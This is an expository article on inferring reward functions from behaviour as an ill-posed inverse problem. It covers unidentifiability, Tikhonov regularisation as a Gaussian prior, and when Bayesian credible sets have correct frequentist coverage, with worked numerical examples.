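# Inferring a human's reward function from behaviour: ill-posedness, Gaussian priors and what the posterior uncertainty means

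## Inverse problems and reward functions: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out what someone values from a record of what they do. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action and which analysts take to represent the person's values. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse task starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives typical cases: labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health researchers who study physicians' treatment decisions, and engineers who want a vehicle to drive the way expert drivers do.

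Some methods return a single reward function. Others return a probability distribution over reward functions, which provides error bars. Such a method might estimate that a commuter values a saved minute at 0.30, give or take 0.08. That 0.08 may not be comparable to the margin of error on a laboratory measurement. Part of it may come from noise in the record of the commuter's behaviour, which a longer record would reduce. Another part may come from an assumption the analyst made before looking at any behaviour, and a longer record might not reduce that part at all.

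Both parts already turn up in problems that have nothing to do with people, so it is easier to begin there.

### Recovering speed from distance

An inverse problem is the task of recovering an unknown cause u from observed effects f. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, write it as f = Au + ε, where ε is noise and A is the forward map, the rule that turns the unknown into the data. In their simplest example, A is integration. Suppose a car's log records the distance covered so far at each moment, and we want to know its speed. Distance is the integral of speed, so recovering the speed means differentiating the log. With N evenly spaced readings over one unit of time, we subtract each reading from the next and multiply by N − 1.

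The multiplication amplifies errors in the readings. With 1,001 readings, each wrong by at most 0.001, two neighbouring errors can differ by 0.002, and multiplying by 1,000 turns this into an error of 2 in the speed. More frequent readings make the possible error larger, and in the continuous version it has no limit. If a ripple δ·sin(2πkx), with height δ and k cycles, is added to the exact log, the resulting error in the speed has height 2πkδ. A ripple of height 0.001 with a thousand cycles therefore causes an error of about 6.3, and a faster ripple of the same height causes a larger one.

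In 1902, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists for every possible set of data, the solution is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed. Differentiation fails the third condition. It can also fail the first because, as *Methods of Solving Ill-Posed Problems* (2012) notes, a noisy log may not be the integral of any admissible function.

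Whether a problem is ill-posed also depends on how one measures error. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) makes this point with the same example. Differentiation is stable if "a small error" means that both the log and its slope are nearly right. But the slope is the speed, so anyone who has measured it has no inverse problem left to solve.

### Two failures under one name

An inverse problem can be ill-posed in two ways, which need quite different remedies. The solution may be unstable, meaning that only one answer fits perfect data but a little noise can make the recovered answer badly wrong. Or it may be non-unique, meaning that many answers fit even perfect data.

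The car log problem is unstable, but its solution is unique, because exact distances would determine the speed. As an example of non-uniqueness, Bednarski and Roith describe an imaging method for very small objects, in which a detector records the intensity of a scattered wave but not its phase. Sliding the object sideways doesn't change the intensities, so a better detector would not help locate it.

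Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, use a formulation that shows how different the two failures are. They split the unknown function into components. The data contain component i multiplied by a factor κᵢ, with added noise of variance 1/n, where n acts as the sample size. Recovering the component requires dividing by κᵢ, which changes the noise variance to 1/(nκᵢ²).

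For integration, κᵢ is roughly 1/(πi). The hundredth component therefore arrives some 300 times weaker than it started, and estimating it takes about 100,000 times as much data as estimating a component that arrives at full strength. If κᵢ is zero, however, the data on that component are only noise, and no n is large enough to estimate it. Knapik and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the forward map is injective, meaning that different unknowns always produce different noiseless data. The assumption is true for integration but not for reward functions, as we will see from the earliest work on inferring them.

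### States, actions and noisy choices

Most work on reward inference models repeated choice as a Markov decision process. For a commuter, a state is their situation, such as being at home on a rainy morning, and an action is something they can do there, such as taking the bus. Each action leads to further states with certain probabilities, since the bus may get stuck in traffic. The reward function f(s, a) assigns a number to action a in state s, perhaps −2 for cycling in the rain. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets the weight of later rewards, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 tomorrow counts for 9 today. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as an 80% chance of taking the bus on a rainy morning.

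In the classical version the commuter follows a policy that maximises the expected value of

f(s₀, a₀) + γf(s₁, a₁) + γ²f(s₂, a₂) + …

Real commuters do not always take the best action, as a perfect maximiser would. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann choice model, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/λ). Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets how random the choice is. If Q is 1 higher for the bus than for the bicycle and λ is 1, the commuter takes the bus 73% of the time. This rises to 99.995% when λ is 0.1 and falls close to 50% when λ is very large.

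Kang derives this choice rule from two different explanations of behaviour. In the economists' explanation, the person always takes the best option, but the value of each option includes a random shock that the analyst cannot see. In the machine-learning explanation, the person gains a bonus for varied behaviour. If the scales are matched, both explanations give identical choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions can separate them. This is a first, fairly mild example of how different accounts of a person can fit the same behaviour equally well.

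### From behaviour back to reward

Reward inference is an inverse problem. The forward map takes a reward function to a policy, and the analyst tries to recover the reward function from the policy or, more often, from a finite record of choices.

Other fields studied this question before machine learning did. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed it for automatic control. Given a rule that steers a machine, he wanted to find "all performance indices", or measures of success, by which no other rule would do better. He was therefore looking for a set of answers, and he gave a full analysis for a class of linear systems with quadratic losses. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s to recover utilities from choices. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning, and Ng and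 Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked it out for Markov decision processes.

Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, and it always includes the constant reward. If every action in every state earns the same, then anything the commuter does is optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To address it, they preferred, among the rewards that fit, one that maximises the observed policy's advantage over the alternatives. This produces an answer, but nothing in the commuter's behaviour is evidence that their real preferences are so clear-cut.

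More experiments do not rule out the constant reward either. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) considered an analyst who watches the same person in a series of different environments, and found that the constant reward fits the person's behaviour in every such series.

In the famous example, a constant reward explains all behaviour, but Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is true only when the person is a strict maximiser. Under the Boltzmann model, a commuter with constant rewards and the same number of options every day would take each option equally often, so a few weeks of nothing but bus rides would be strong evidence against constant rewards. However, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that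 even complete knowledge of a Boltzmann policy in one environment leaves one free number in the reward function for every state, so the reward function is still not unique.

A one-off choice between bus and bicycle is enough to show both failures. With λ = 1, the value of the bus minus the value of the bicycle equals the logarithm of the odds of taking the bus. This difference is 6.9 for a commuter who takes the bus 999 times in 1,000, and 9.2 for one who takes it 9,999 times in 10,000. Over 100 mornings, both commuters will most likely take the bus every time, so the record hardly distinguishes them. This instability would largely disappear with a record of 100,000 mornings. Adding 5 to the values of both the bus and the bicycle, however, leaves the odds unchanged, so even a record of a million mornings could not distinguish the new values from the original ones.

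An analyst who only wants to imitate the observed behaviour can use any of the fitting rewards, since all of them lead to it. Some differences between them are also harmless in any setting, such as a change of scale, which Amin and Singh compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. Other differences matter for predicting behaviour in a new setting. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when the policies around them change, so a forecast needs the rewards behind the rules. For example, two reward functions may rank every route the commuter has ever had available in the same order but rank a new tram line differently.

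### Posterior, coverage and three senses of "meaningful"

A Bayesian analyst can keep every reward that fits the data instead of picking one. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before seeing the data, and weights each reward by how probable it makes the data. This gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. Tikhonov regularisation, a common remedy for instability, even seems to supply the prior. It fits the data while penalising the squared size of the solution, and its answer is the most probable solution under a Gaussian prior. This raises the hope of getting error bars without extra work.

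The error bars are usually a credible set, a region that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 95%. The set's coverage is how often it would contain the true value if that value stayed fixed and the set were recomputed from new data many times. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) calls the spread of the posterior "a common measure of uncertainty", but a 95% credible set need not have 95% coverage.

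An example with one parameter shows this. Let θ be how much more a commuter values a quiet street than a fast one. The analyst has one observation of θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation 0.5. The posterior mean is then 0.2 times the observation, and the 95% interval extends 0.88 to either side. If θ is 0, the interval contains it practically always. If θ is 1, the interval contains it about 65% of the time. If θ is 2, it almost never does. The interval contains θ 95% of the time only on average, over commuters whose values of θ follow the prior.

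Knapik and colleagues recall that in smooth models with a few parameters, Bayesian credible sets and ordinary confidence regions agree in the limit as the amount of data grows, under mild conditions on the prior. They stress that no corresponding general theorem exists when the unknown is a whole function.

Calling the uncertainty about a reward function meaningful could mean several things. One is that the uncertainty is coherent, so the error bars show what a person with this prior and this model of choice ought to believe after seeing the behaviour. The interval for θ meets that standard whatever the true value is, because coherence depends only on the prior, the model and the data. Another is that the uncertainty has correct coverage, which the interval badly lacks when θ is 2.

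Or they could mean that it is useful for decisions, which doesn't correspond closely to either of the other meanings. Suppose a navigation program must choose between the quiet street and the fast one, so only the sign of θ matters. If θ is 2 and the program decides by the centre of the posterior, it correctly chooses the quiet street about 98% of the time, even though its 95% interval almost never contains the true value. If the program instead had to ask the commuter whenever the interval included zero, it would ask 99% of the time with the same θ and error bars.

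## How Tikhonov regularisation becomes a Gaussian prior

Tikhonov regularisation takes its name from the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, whose work on integral equations made it widely known. Statisticians call it ridge regression, the name Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard used in 1970 for a remedy against unstable regression coefficients. Both names refer to the same recipe. Write y for the data, u for the unknown and K for the forward map, which is now a matrix. Ordinary least squares looks for the u that makes the misfit ‖y − Ku‖² smallest, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Tikhonov regularisation instead minimises

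‖y − Ku‖² + α‖u‖²

The penalty weight α is a positive number. A larger α gives a smaller solution that fits the data less closely. The method is defined without using probability.

### From the prior to the penalty

A Bayesian analyst starts elsewhere, with two assumptions. The data are y = Ku + ε, where the entries of the noise ε are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². Before seeing the data, the analyst also takes the entries of u to be independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance τ². In symbols, leaving out constants that do not involve u:

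p(y | u) ∝ exp(−‖y − Ku‖² / 2σ²)

p(u) ∝ exp(−‖u‖² / 2τ²)

Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior density. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log p(u | y) = ‖y − Ku‖² / 2σ² + ‖u‖² / 2τ² + constant

The most probable u is the one that makes this sum smallest. Multiplying through by 2σ² does not move the minimum, and it leaves

‖y − Ku‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖u‖² + constant

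This is Tikhonov regularisation with α = σ²/τ², the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The penalty is heavier when the data are noisier or the prior is narrower.

The sum is quadratic in u, so the posterior is itself Gaussian. Completing the square gives its mean m and covariance C:

m = (KᵀK + αI)⁻¹Kᵀy

C = σ²(KᵀK + αI)⁻¹

The textbook *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) distinguishes the posterior mean from the MAP estimate, which is the posterior's highest point. In general the two differ. In one of its examples, the prior is uniform between −1 and 1, and a noisy reading of 2 puts the MAP estimate at 1, the edge of that range, while the mean lies inside it. The posterior here is Gaussian, and a Gaussian peaks at its mean, so the Tikhonov solution is both the MAP estimate and the posterior mean.

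### Shrinking one component at a time

A change of coordinates makes the formulas easier to read. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, rotates the unknown and the data so that K simply multiplies component i by a factor κᵢ. Rotation does not affect the prior or the noise, because each has the same variance in every direction. The problem splits into separate problems with one reading each, yᵢ = κᵢuᵢ + εᵢ. Define the weight

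wᵢ = κᵢ² / (κᵢ² + α)

The posterior mean of uᵢ is wᵢ times the naive estimate yᵢ/κᵢ, and the posterior variance is (1 − wᵢ) times the prior variance. If κᵢ is zero, there is no naive estimate, wᵢ is zero, and the posterior for uᵢ is the prior.

The penalty cures instability by limiting how much the noise in each component can grow. In the car log problem, where κᵢ is roughly 1/(πi), a penalty weight of 0.0001 leaves the first few components almost unchanged, halves the 32nd and multiplies the 100th by 0.09. The noise in the 100th component then grows 29-fold instead of 314-fold, and no component's noise grows more than 50-fold. The penalty also introduces bias, because it flattens real bursts of acceleration along with the noise.

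### Three meters

Suppose three quantities u₁, u₂ and u₃ all have the true value 1, and an analyst has a meter for each. The meter for u₁ responds at full strength, the meter for u₂ responds at a tenth of full strength, and the meter for u₃ is broken and shows only noise. In matrix form, K = diag(1, 0.1, 0). The noise has standard deviation 0.1. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose it happens to be zero this time, though the analyst doesn't know this. The readings are then 1, 0.1 and 0.

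Reducing the prior standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 raises α from 0.01 to 1.

| Prior s.d. | Quantity | Weight | Posterior mean | Posterior s.d. | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| 1 | u₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.89 to 1.89 |
| 1 | u₃ | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| 0.1 | u₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.1 | u₂ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.20 |
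| 0.1 | u₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

With the same meters and readings, all three intervals contain the true value under the wide prior, but none does under the narrow prior. There, the true value of u₁ lies seven posterior standard deviations from the centre of its interval, and those of u₂ and u₃ lie about ten from theirs.

More data would fix some of this. If the analyst averaged 10,000 readings from each meter, the narrow prior would give a mean of 0.99 for u₂ with a standard deviation of 0.01, and u₁ would be more accurate still. The estimate for u₃ would remain 0, with a standard deviation of 0.10. *Consistency and efficiency of Bayesian estimators in generalised linear inverse problems* (2011) shows that, in general, as the noise vanishes, the posterior variance shrinks in proportion to the noise variance in the directions that the data determine, and in proportion to the prior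 variance in the rest. Removing the penalty on u₃ would not help, because every value of u₃ would then be equally good and the posterior would not be a probability distribution.

*Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* notes that a large posterior covariance may indicate that the data contain too little information. A small one doesn't necessarily mean that the data contain enough, because it can also come from the prior. In the table, the standard deviation is 0.10 both for u₁ under the wide prior, where it comes from a working meter, and for u₃ under the narrow prior, where it comes from the analyst's choice of prior. Comparing each posterior with its prior distinguishes the two cases, since the reading reduced the variance of u₁ by 99% but left the variance of u₃ unchanged.

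The formula for C also does not contain y, so, as Knapik and colleagues note, the data move the centre of the posterior but not its spread. The analyst could have filled in the column of standard deviations before taking any readings. Under the narrow prior, the reading for u₁ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a reading of 1 is seven standard deviations from the mean. Even such a surprising reading does not make the analyst less sure of the answer, because the posterior standard deviation is 0.07, exactly what it would have been after a reading of 0.

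### Penalties on whole functions

So far we have assumed that the entries of u are independent under the prior. This would be unrealistic for a car's speed, which hardly changes in a tenth of a second. The usual remedy is to replace the prior covariance τ²I with a matrix Λ that makes neighbouring entries correlated. The derivation is otherwise unchanged, and the penalty becomes σ²uᵀΛ⁻¹u.

For a function, the counterpart of Λ is a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²). If ℓ is one second, the car's speeds a tenth of a second apart have a prior correlation of 0.995, and speeds three seconds apart have one of 0.01. The resulting prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian.

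For an unknown function f, the Tikhonov penalty becomes the squared kernel norm ‖f‖², a measure of size that grows as f gets rougher. Kernel ridge regression picks the f that minimises the average squared misfit over n readings plus a weight times ‖f‖². Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, show that this f is exactly the posterior mean under the Gaussian process prior with the same kernel, provided the weight is σ²/n, where the n appears only because the misfit is an average. The result goes back to George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba in 1970.

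Knapik and colleagues study priors that show how a kernel encodes smoothness. The prior variance of component i falls as a power of i. If it falls as 1/i³, the hundredth component, a rapid ripple, has a millionth of the first component's variance, so the penalty on a ripple is a million times the penalty on a slow wave of the same size. Choosing the power means deciding, before seeing any data, how jagged the true function is likely to be. For a reward function, a kernel over situations similarly sets in advance which situations a person is likely to value alike.

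The line-by-line derivation above does not carry over as it stands from vectors to functions. Under the simple prior with d entries, the penalty ‖u‖²/τ² is zero at the most probable u, which is zero, but about d for a typical draw. Typical draws therefore move further from the most probable point as d grows. In the infinite-dimensional case, as Kanagawa and colleagues explain, a draw from the prior has an infinite kernel norm with probability one. There is also no ordinary density to maximise. Agapiou, Larsson and Stuart (2012), in *Posterior Contraction Rates for the Bayesian Approach to Linear Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, recover the same mean and covariance by working with the inverse of the covariance. The equivalence still holds, but as a statement about the posterior mean. That mean is smoother than the functions the prior generates, so a plot of the estimate alone gives a poor idea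 of what the analyst assumed.

Kanagawa and colleagues also derive the error bars without using probability. The square root of the sum of the posterior variance at a new point and the noise variance is the largest error that kernel ridge regression can make in predicting a new reading there, over all combinations of function and noise whose joint norm is at most 1. For larger norms, the bound grows in proportion to the norm, so error bars without a prior still depend on the size of the unknowns. In the example of the three meters, the truth has a squared norm of 3 under the wide prior and 300 under the narrow one, so guaranteed bounds would be 1.7 and 17 times the posterior standard deviations. To know which multiple to use, the analyst would have to know the size of u₃, which no working meter measures.

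### What the shared estimate justifies

Someone who believes the Gaussian prior and has modelled the noise correctly should compute the Tikhonov solution with α = σ²/τ² and can report C as their uncertainty. Most users of Tikhonov regularisation instead chose α because it worked, and only later learned that some prior would have given the same value.

One way to choose α is the discrepancy principle, which raises the penalty until the misfit is as large as noise alone would produce. For three readings with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the expected squared misfit is 0.03, and the principle selects an α of about 0.17. This α corresponds to a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.24, which nobody ever held as a belief. The matching posterior gives 0.85 ± 0.09 for u₁, 0.06 ± 0.24 for u₂ and 0 ± 0.24 for u₃ (one standard deviation each), and the 95% intervals for u₂ and u₃ miss the truth.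 The error bar on u₃ is especially hard to defend because the readings for u₁ and u₂ alone determined it, since the broken meter's misfit is the same for every α.

Cross-validation is another common way to choose α. It hides part of the data, fits the rest and keeps the α that best predicts the hidden part. This is a good reason to trust the fitted model's predictions of further readings, but it gives only α, which is the ratio σ²/τ² of the noise variance to the prior variance. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the posterior mean depends on the two variances only through this ratio, while the covariance depends on each separately. For example, an α of 0.01 is compatible with σ = 0.1 and τ = 1, and also with σ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1. Both pairs give estimates of 0.99, 0.50 and 0 from the same readings, but the posterior standard deviations are a tenth as large with the second pair.

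Even some work in Bayesian form treats the prior as something to tune. Agapiou and colleagues let τ vary with the noise level so that the posterior converges to the truth as fast as possible. This is a good way to design an estimator, but it makes τ hard to read as a belief, because a belief about u held before the experiment would not depend on the precision of the instruments.

A more fundamental objection comes from Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*. Researchers often read a penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior, so that a penalty on the sum of absolute values, for instance, becomes a Laplace prior. Gribonval shows that, for removing Gaussian noise from a signal, the posterior mean under any prior also solves a penalised least squares problem, but the penalty is generally not the negative logarithm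 of that prior. The same minimisation may therefore give the MAP estimate under one prior and the posterior mean under another, and the formula alone does not show which the analyst intended. Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?*, extended the result to linear inverse problems. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, found that posterior means under a variant of Poisson noise also solve penalised least squares problems, so a squared misfit does not necessarily imply Gaussian noise either.

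This matters less for the quadratic penalty than for other penalties if the noise is Gaussian with a known variance. The posterior mean, as a function of every possible reading, then determines the prior. So if the Tikhonov estimate is someone's exact posterior mean for all readings, their prior must be Gaussian on every component that the readings reflect. Liu (2026) shows in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?* that with a Gaussian prior, one quadratic penalty gives the posterior mean at every noise level. If the prior is instead confined to a bounded region, no single penalty does so at even two noise levels, unless the prior puts all its probability on one point. The practical difference can be slight, though. For a signal that is either −1 or 1, Liu took the penalty that is exact at noise variance 2 and reused it at variance 3, which added only 0.0026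 to the mean squared error.

Few people who use Tikhonov regularisation insist on anything so exact. They can rely on a weaker justification, which is that the Tikhonov estimate has the smallest mean squared error of any linear estimate for a prior of any shape with mean 0 and variance τ² in each component. Suppose each of the three metered quantities is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. The variance is 1, so the best linear estimates are again 0.99, 0.50 and 0, and the standard deviations under the wide prior correctly describe their average error. But the actual posterior differs from the Gaussian one. Given the reading of 0.1 for u₂, the value 1 is about 88% probable, and the posterior has a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.65. A reading of 0.3 would have reduced the standard deviation to 0.10, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.71 for both readings. For u₃, both posteriors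 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the Gaussian posterior peaks at 0, a value u₃ cannot take.

The error bars can change even when the Tikhonov estimate remains the exact posterior mean for every reading. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, treat the covariance of a Gaussian process as uncertain and average over it. This gives a Student-t process, which allows more extreme values. Tracey and Wolpert (2018), in *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes*, show that its posterior mean is identical to the Gaussian one, but its posterior covariance grows when the data vary more than expected under the prior. This does not contradict the uniqueness of the Gaussian prior, because the noise is no longer Gaussian if the Student-t distribution covers the unknown and the noise together.

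In the three-meter example, this change leaves the estimates at 0.50, 0.01 and 0 if we keep the narrow prior's covariance and use five degrees of freedom (the setting that controls how common extreme values are). The standard deviations triple to 0.21, 0.30 and 0.30 because the reading for u₁ was so surprising, but all three 95% intervals still miss the truth. The standard deviation of u₃ triples even though its meter is broken, because the Student-t model assumes that all three quantities and the noise share one unknown scale.

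## When the posterior spread can be trusted in ordinary inverse problems

In the earlier example of the quiet street, the 95% interval from a single observation almost never contained the commuter's true preference of 2. Coverage rises to 42% with 10 observations, 88% with 100 and 94% with 1,000. The prior is still as far from the truth, but it has only as much weight as four observations, so a long record outweighs it.

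The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this a general result for models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. Nickl (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, gives a clear statement of it. Suppose an analyst has n observations from a smooth model whose true parameter is θ₀. For large n,

posterior ≈ N(θ̂, I(θ₀)⁻¹/n)

Here θ̂ is an estimate with the smallest achievable variance, such as the maximum likelihood estimate or the posterior mean. I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of one observation changes with θ. If the analyst repeated the experiment many times, θ̂ would scatter around θ₀ with the same covariance, I(θ₀)⁻¹/n. The posterior therefore has the right width, and a 95% credible set has about 95% coverage. The prior does not affect the limit, as long as it has positive density in a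 neighbourhood of θ₀.

### Functions have too many components

A function has infinitely many components, and at any sample size n the prior outweighs the data on most of them. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, points out that most of the difficulties already arise with a finite number of parameters that grows like the square root of n.

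The best-known negative result comes from Cox's *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Regression*, a 1986 technical report that became a journal article in 1993. In Cox's setting, a smooth function is drawn from a Gaussian prior and measured at n evenly spaced points with Gaussian noise. An analyst who uses that same prior reports a ball around the posterior mean that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Cox proved that for almost every function drawn from the prior, the ball's coverage falls below any given positive level at infinitely many sample sizes.

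Cox's result is compatible with the fact that coverage averaged over draws from the prior has to be 95%. As Cox also showed, at any fixed large n the coverage is at least 95% for most functions drawn from the prior, and the bad sample sizes differ from function to function. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) proves that intervals in regressions with many coefficients also have their stated coverage on average if the prior matches the process that generated the truth.

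Freedman explained the mechanism in a simpler setting, where the analyst observes each component directly with noise of variance 1/n. He compared the distribution that the posterior implies for the squared distance between the posterior mean and the truth with the distribution that repeated data sets from a fixed truth produce. With a few parameters, the two distributions agree as n grows. With infinitely many, shrinkage biases the estimate in a way that depends on the particular truth, and this bias shifts the squared distance by an amount that stays comparable to its random variation. The random variation is also smaller than the posterior implies because, in Freedman's words, "some Bayesian randomness is reinterpreted as bias".

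Freedman's formulas also show how large the effect is. Suppose the prior variances of the components fall as 1/i⁴, the rate for integrated Brownian motion, which was Cox's main example. Then, at a given large n, the coverage of the 95% ball is between 93% and 97% for about two-thirds of the functions drawn from the prior, and below 50% for fewer than one in a trillion. The shift keeps drifting as n grows, so coverage is disastrously low at some n for every function, but for a typical function the first such n has billions of digits.

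Cox's theorem is therefore a poor reason to distrust error bars that come from a correct prior. Freedman's warning applies when the prior may be wrong. Freedman wrote that Bayesians should be cautious "unless they are convinced of the fine details of their priors", and smoothness turns out to be the detail that matters most. Anyone who wants coverage in such a problem has to calculate it.

### Prior smoothness against true smoothness

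Knapik and colleagues did that calculation for linear inverse problems, in the component-by-component model described earlier (factors κᵢ, noise variance 1/n). Three numbers describe the problem:

- p is the degree of ill-posedness. The factors κᵢ fall as i⁻ᵖ, so p is 1 for integration and larger for forward maps that blur more.
- α is the smoothness of the prior. The prior variance of uᵢ is 1/i^(1+2α), so a larger α makes rapid ripples less probable.
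- β is the smoothness of the truth. It is large if the true components fall quickly, in the sense that the sum of i^(2β)uᵢ² is finite.

The data outweigh the prior on component i when nκᵢ² is larger than i^(1+2α), the inverse of the prior variance. This happens for components up to roughly

N = n^(1/(1+2α+2p))

Below N, the estimate follows the data. Above N, it stays close to zero whatever the truth is, so the estimate misses the part of the true function that lies beyond N. The size of this missing part, which is the bias, can be as large as N^(−β). The posterior spread is of order N^(−α), because beyond N the posterior is practically the prior. (These orders hold as long as β is less than 1 + 2α + 2p.)

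The total error is of the order of the larger of the two, so the posterior closes in on the truth at a rate of n^(−min(α,β)/(1+2α+2p)), called the contraction rate. For a given β, this rate is fastest when α equals β. For integration (p = 1) with α = β = 1, the error falls as n^(−1/5), so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data. With α = 5 and the same β, it takes 10 trillion times as much.

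Coverage depends on the ratio of bias to spread, which can be as large as N^(α−β). If the prior is smoother than the truth, this ratio can grow without limit as data accumulate. The ball then shrinks faster than its centre approaches the truth, and Knapik and colleagues prove that coverage tends to 0 for some truths of smoothness β, though not for all, since a function that satisfies the condition for β may be much smoother. If the prior is rougher than the truth, the bias becomes negligible and coverage tends to 1. When α = β, coverage tends to 1 for each fixed truth, but at any given n it can be far lower for some truths of comparable size.

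The true functions in Cox's result are draws from the prior, and they fall just on the wrong side of this border. Draws from a prior of smoothness α have every smoothness below α but not α itself, so the prior is slightly too smooth for them.

A 95% credible ball with coverage 1 is larger than it needs to be, but only modestly. The squared distance between a posterior draw and the posterior mean is a sum over many components, so its fluctuations largely cancel and nearly all draws lie at about the same distance from the mean. The truth also lies at a nearly constant but somewhat smaller distance from the mean. The ball therefore almost always contains the truth, although its radius is only a constant factor larger than that of an exact 95% confidence ball. Knapik and colleagues therefore recommend a prior slightly rougher than the truth, which loses a little accuracy but gives error bars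 of the right order of magnitude.

An analyst can also multiply the prior standard deviations by a factor that changes with n. Widening a prior that is too smooth can restore the best rate no matter how smooth the prior is, but narrowing one that is too rough can do so only if the truth's smoothness β is at most 1 + 2α + 2p. Choosing the factor still requires knowing β.

The same pattern holds when the data are readings at n separate points rather than the continuous noisy record that Knapik and colleagues assume. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* again finds zero coverage for priors that are too smooth and very conservative credible sets for priors that are too rough. It also covers the heat equation, where the task is to recover an initial temperature profile from a later one. Heat flow damps the ripples in the profile exponentially, so the error falls only as a power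 of log n. With β = 1, halving the error means going from 1,000 readings to a trillion.

### A simulated example

Knapik and colleagues illustrated their theorems with the integration problem, which is the car log problem in another form. The true function had components sin(i)/i^(3/2), which corresponds to β = 1, and the priors had α between 0.5 and 5. With n = 1,000 and α = 1, the 95% bands contained the true curve in almost all simulated data sets, though the estimates were poor. With α = 5, the estimates were worse and the bands much narrower. With n = 100 million, the bands for α = 5 had shrunk to what looked like a single line and still missed a bump in the true curve.

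Applying the posterior formulas to this true function shows how this happens. In the table, the bias is the distance between the true function and the average estimate, and the spread is the square root of the total posterior variance. The true function has size 0.91.

| Prior smoothness α | Bias, n = 1,000 | Spread, n = 1,000 | Bias, n = 100 million | Spread, n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
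| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.008 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.0065 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.0027 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.054 | 0.14 | 0.0010 |

With α = 5, the extra data reduce the spread 54-fold but the bias only 2.5-fold, so the ratio of bias to spread rises from about 6 to about 140. The estimate has improved, but the posterior has become much worse by this ratio, which is the measure that matters for coverage. An analyst who watched only the error bars would miss this.

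In the table, the bias for α = 1 is smaller than the spread at both sample sizes, but in the simulation with n = 100 million, the band for α = 1 missed the true curve near the bump, and only the band for α = 0.5 captured it. The results differ because the table measures distance over the whole curve, while a band consists of a separate interval at each point. Knapik and colleagues show that the border for the value at a single point is α = β − 1/2, rather than α = β. A prior with α between these two borders is therefore rough enough for the whole curve but too smooth for its value at a single point.

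### Smooth averages

Some questions are much easier than recovering the whole curve. Suppose we want a weighted average of the car's speed u over a stretch of time, with weights ψ that rise gradually from zero and fall gradually back to it. Distance f is the integral of speed, so integration by parts gives

∫ψu = −∫ψ′f

The right-hand side contains the distance log and the slope of the weights, and we know that slope exactly. We don't have to differentiate the noisy log, so the problem is no longer ill-posed, and the error falls as 1/√n, as for an ordinary average.

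For summaries of this kind, Knapik and colleagues prove a Bernstein–von Mises theorem. In the limit, the posterior standard deviation of the summary matches the actual sampling error, the bias is negligible, and a 95% interval has exactly 95% coverage. The theorem requires a summary smooth enough to cancel the ill-posedness of the forward map and a prior that is not too smooth. With p = 1 and β = 1, triangular weights allow any α below 1. Smoother weights allow smoother priors, and weights with about five continuous derivatives would make even the prior with α = 5 acceptable in the limit. The theorem doesn't cover the speed at a single instant or an average over an interval with sharp ends.

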